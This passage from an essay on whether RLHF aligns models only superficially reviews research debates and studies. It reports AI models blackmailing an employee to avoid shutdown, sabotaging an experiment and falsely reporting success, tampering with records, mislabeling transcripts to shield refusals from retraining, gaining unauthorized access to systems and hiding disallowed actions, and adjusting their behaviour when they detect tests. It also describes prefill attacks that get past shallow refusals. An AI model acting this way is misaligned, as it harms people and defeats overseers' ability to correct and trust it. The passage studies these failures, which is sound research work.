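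davidad's deeper concern was the difference between a rater's quick click and the verdict of a whole research group with unlimited time. Filtering doesn't remove that difference. Erik Jenner, another participant, pointed out that the answers people find easiest to understand may tend to be false. If so, selecting hard enough for approval will find false answers by either method. Shlegeris fully agreed with davidad that human feedback is systematically wrong, so the technical dispute left the main problem where Casper and colleagues had put it, in the feedback.

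### Whether RLHF hides failures

In 2024 the LessWrong post *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argued that RLHF makes alignment worse by covering up failures. Others in the discussion replied that this was false of current models. They wrote that leading models don't by default explain how to make anthrax or build bombs, largely because of techniques like RLHF. The critic answered that RLHF teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognize as bad. A test that counts those actions will therefore show improvement almost by definition, whatever happens to the dangers that people can't recognize.

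The critic is right that the test overstates the improvement, but that doesn't mean the model got worse. Suppose a model has 100 faults, 80 of which raters can recognize, and RLHF removes 76 of those. A test that counts only recognizable faults shows a 95% improvement, when the real one is 76%. To make the model worse overall, RLHF would have to add more than 76 hidden faults, or a few that do far more harm than the ones it removed. The second possibility deserves some weight, since Casper and colleagues expect that people will struggle to notice many of RLHF's failures.

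Critics who say RLHF hides failures also worry that researchers will stop looking for causes once the symptoms are gone. Christiano answered in 2023 that companies could fix most of the same symptoms with cruder methods, so avoiding RLHF wouldn't have forced them to find deeper solutions. Researchers could still train models without RLHF, and RLHF made it easier to build realistic examples of models that mislead their overseers. Shlegeris expects superficially aligned models to fool some researchers and policymakers. But he thinks a little RLHF is enough to produce such models, so a boycott by safety researchers wouldn't have made much difference.

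### Current models and superhuman ones

Some safety researchers have since become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected.

Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also calls most current models "pretty well aligned." Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, remains very worried about later ones. In late 2025 people could still read the record of what a model had done and judge whether it was acceptable, so developers could find and correct faults. People would lose that ability with systems smarter than they are. The misaligned personas that researchers had found were also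 easy cases, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning. A more capable model could adopt a misaligned persona that is better at hiding.

Hubinger's greatest concern is reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company for profit. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Such training rewards a model for gathering resources and influence, and it could produce an agent that pretends to be aligned in order to keep its own goals. The rewards come from results, not raters' opinions, so this danger could exist without RLHF in the narrow sense. Hubinger thought developers had done little of this training by then but were clearly moving toward it.

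Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. By November 2026, Christiano thought this period might be nearly over. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

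Christiano gave the same warning that month in a Toronto lecture series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both men regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure." Hinton's reason, which was close to the goals reading, was that a system can learn to produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

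Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field retells it, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then created a second agent that posed as a user and helped persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. The story shows that a model can set out to deceive a human reviewer, which is a severe form of the oversight problem. It doesn't show that RLHF taught the agent to do so, since developers also train agents on whether they complete their tasks. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants.

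These warnings are compatible with his 2023 defense of RLHF, since he never expected RLHF to be enough for very powerful models. He now expects such models much sooner than most people do. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) also cites the "continued difficulty of alignment." According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

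## Whether trained good behavior carries over to new situations

Experiments can test two versions of the claim that RLHF only works on the surface. The first is that training changes only the start of a response, so a model that has begun a harmful answer finishes it. The second is that training changes behavior only in situations like the training examples, so a model that behaves well in a chat misbehaves when given tools and a task. Researchers have found both problems and reduced them with more training.

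### How deep into a response

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply is the probability that the model starts one times the probability that it continues once it has started. Suppose a base model starts a harmful reply 50% of the time and then continues 90% of the time, for a total of 45%. Training could reduce the total to 0.09% by cutting only the chance of starting, to 0.1%, or by cutting both chances to 3%. The two resulting models would give harmful replies to ordinary harmful requests equally often. But if the start of a harmful reply is already written, the first model continues it 90% of the time and the second only 3%.

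The chat models of 2024 were more like the first. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with their base models. On harmful answers to 330 requests, the two versions' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When the researchers began the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%, even though it had no safety training. When they began the chat models' replies with part of a harmful answer, the rate rose from near zero to over half.

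The RLHF objective doesn't require this. Its exact optimum multiplies the base probability of every reply by exp(reward/β), including replies that begin badly and then break off. For the base model above, with β = 1 and rewards of −2 for finishing the harmful reply and +2 for breaking off, the optimal model would break off 86% of the time after a harmful start, up from 10%.

Qi and colleagues explain why real training doesn't teach a model to recover after it starts a harmful reply. RLHF scores replies the model writes itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so training can't teach it how to recover from one. People who write example answers don't naturally include replies that start harmfully and then recover, either.

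The researchers trained the Llama chat model further on refusals to 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training cases, they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. After this training, when a reply already contained 40 harmful tokens, the chance of a harmful completion fell from 57% to 4.5%, and the model lost little of its usefulness. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the improvement.

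The remedy also becomes less effective as the harmful reply gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Gemma 2 model trained this way would continue replies that already contained 500 harmful tokens. It refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary chat model almost never refused.

Yet the models' internal states contained information that could have stopped the reply. Chat models use a special marker to show where the assistant's turn begins. Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker again mid-reply and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at that point. The classifier distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families, and the signal became clearer as a harmful reply went on.

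A classifier can find information that a model never uses, but here many of the models could use it. With 100 harmful tokens already written, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue in less than 25% of cases. With the marker inserted, it refused in over 95% of cases, even after 500 tokens.

Qi and colleagues' result supports a modest form of the goals reading, because training had changed how these models began their replies but left much of what followed unchanged. It has little to do with the oversight reading, since any rater could see that the replies were harmful. Zhang and colleagues' result is more encouraging, because the models could recognize harm throughout a reply, though they needed a cue to act on it. That doesn't show that they cared about harm or that RLHF taught them to recognize it. They may have learned to do so from web text.

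### From chat to agentic tasks

In an agentic task, a model uses tools to take a series of actions instead of only answering in a chat. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies did such tasks at fictional companies. In one test, the model read in the company's email that an employee was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, blackmailed him.

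*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause. Most of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary RLHF on chats without tool use, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat but wasn't enough for agents. The researchers also considered whether some part of the training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior. They came to doubt it, partly because misbehavior fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received no special treatment.

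Their explanation is that a model falls back on its pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover. It treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in science fiction would do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it also misbehaved fairly often as Claude. This fits the persona account, in which training refines one character and an unusual prompt can bring out another.

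The obvious fix was to train on near-copies of the test. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept only the responses in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate those responses.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good actions and good reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
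| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the right situation made surprisingly little difference. Choosing the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, and the researchers think that model was bad at identifying good behavior in this setting. This somewhat supports the oversight reading. On that reading, the overseer that failed was a reward model.

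The large improvement came from better reasons. The researchers told the model that was writing the examples to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority, then deleted that instruction before training. The resulting examples had the same good actions, but more of them weighed the ethics of the choice openly. (The "reasons" here are explanations that a user would see, not hidden reasoning.)

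The advice data is the most striking case because it looks so little like the test. A user has a dilemma, such as a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by getting around some oversight, and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and isn't under threat itself. The result also depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

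A model could score low on the test just because it has learned the test, so the researchers also ran a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score without a matching improvement in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It was trained on near-copies and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

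The near-copies are a good example of the "Whack-A-Mole fixes" that critics describe, but the advice data is evidence against their further claim that fine-tuning can't do anything else. The evidence about goals is mixed. After chat-based RLHF, the model's behavior in agentic tasks still came largely from pretraining, as a critic would expect. But a small amount of training on answers then changed what the model did in a very different situation, which is hard to explain if training affects only the cases it covers. However, these tests can't rule out that a model with hidden goals learned from the advice what its developers want to see.

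The study is also limited because Anthropic was testing its own models and used fictional scenarios, which models can sometimes recognize as tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. So its perfect score may have depended partly on recognizing the test.

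Most of the experiments also used supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. Kutasov and colleagues write that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning, and they tested more varied training data in one reinforcement learning experiment. They took chats in which users make harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that were never useful, and varied the developer's instructions more. Behavior on the agentic tests improved slightly faster. Chat-based RLHF therefore seems to be weak partly because the chats lack variety.

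### The same examples, different values

Anthropic also tried teaching the constitution through documents that discuss it and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) examines why such documents help. Its method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on many synthetic documents about its model spec, a statement like Claude's constitution.

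Their clearest experiment used two specs for the same small language model, Llama 3.1-8B. Both specs included the same tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one attributed them to a belief that good things should be affordable and the other to a fondness for American culture. Each version of the model trained on documents about its own spec, and then both trained on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first version preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, which the chats had never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

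This result is direct evidence for one premise of the argument from outputs to goals, that many dispositions fit the same training examples. It is also evidence against another premise, that nothing in training favors the intended disposition, because the developers had chosen the text the model was trained on earlier, and that text favored one disposition. Cheese preferences are a toy case, though, and a small model's stated opinions may not be good evidence of what a capable agent would do.

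Li and colleagues then used a version of the agentic tests in which the model works as a company's email agent and learns that it may be replaced. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that included Buddhist ideas about impermanence, and followed the documents with short chats showing good behavior. Misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% in the open model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in a newer one, Qwen3-32B. Chats with written reasoning but no documents lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

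The advantage may not last with more training. When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on far more chats with written reasoning, the version without the documents nearly caught up, and both scored so close to zero that the test was too easy to tell them apart. The spec also covered the motives that the test provokes, so the test was less novel for this model than it would have been for one trained only on general principles.

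In another comparison, Qwen2.5-32B trained on bare rules reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 2% when the spec explained the values behind each rule, but only to 12% when the spec instead added more detailed rules of the same total length.

This evidence weakens the literal claim that training leaves a model's goals unchanged, because training determined which value a model applied to new subjects. It doesn't show that RLHF in the narrow sense can do the same, since much of the effect came from the documents, which aren't human feedback.

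### Fixing one fault at a time

Training against one narrow problem can carry over to new situations more than the critics' view suggests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure these problems, so the result is only weak evidence about faults that nobody has noticed.

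An OpenAI experiment is closer to RLHF because it used reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic scenarios, and it improved on a broad range of alignment tests. OpenAI didn't release the training details. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with their own data on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. For now, the evidence that rewarding good traits generalizes broadly is encouraging but rather thin.

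Bad behavior can also spread through training data that doesn't visibly show it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied Google's Gemini, which learns in part by imitating another model's responses. Removing the responses that showed a bad trait often failed to remove the trait. For blackmail in the agentic test, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the responses eliminated the behavior, but dropping the prompts did not. Nobody yet knows what in the remaining data carries the trait. A developer who deletes every visible example of a fault may still be training the model to have it. This supports the critics' complaint about patching, but the finding concerns imitation rather than RLHF.

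### New failures in newer models

By summer 2026 Anthropic had largely trained the original blackmail behavior out of its models. Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures by testing models from six companies in simulated workplaces, and found several.

In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a key file with zeros and reporting success. Only one other model acted covertly, and only once, but many openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission. In another scenario, a company founder asks for help hiding a payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch and colleagues think the models that helped with such requests had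 generally failed to notice the harm, which is a simpler problem than having the wrong goals.

In a more controlled experiment, researchers asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction, such as one to help run a surveillance system. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When told instead that transcripts labeled "compliant" would be used this way, it gave the wrong label 3% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced the mislabeling. But when the researchers kept the looser definition and offered an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 17% of the time.

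This result fits poorly with the literal goals reading. Claude presumably learned to refuse to help with surveillance from its safety training, and that value carried over to a new role, where it led the model to deceive the people it was working for. The experiment gives more support to the oversight reading, at least for schemes where AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Casper and colleagues had warned that such helpers would have to be aligned themselves, and here the helper sided with the model it was judging.

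These failures are easy to overinterpret. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce them and adjusted those scenarios against particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank companies or predict how often similar failures happen in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that summer in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and the one the UK AI Security Institute reported. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and in the first three cases a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of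 a narrow task.

Incidents like these helped change the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. The team now investigates what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, and Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Reading a model's outputs may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This gives some support to the oversight reading, since people who can't see how a model reached an answer have less to judge it by.
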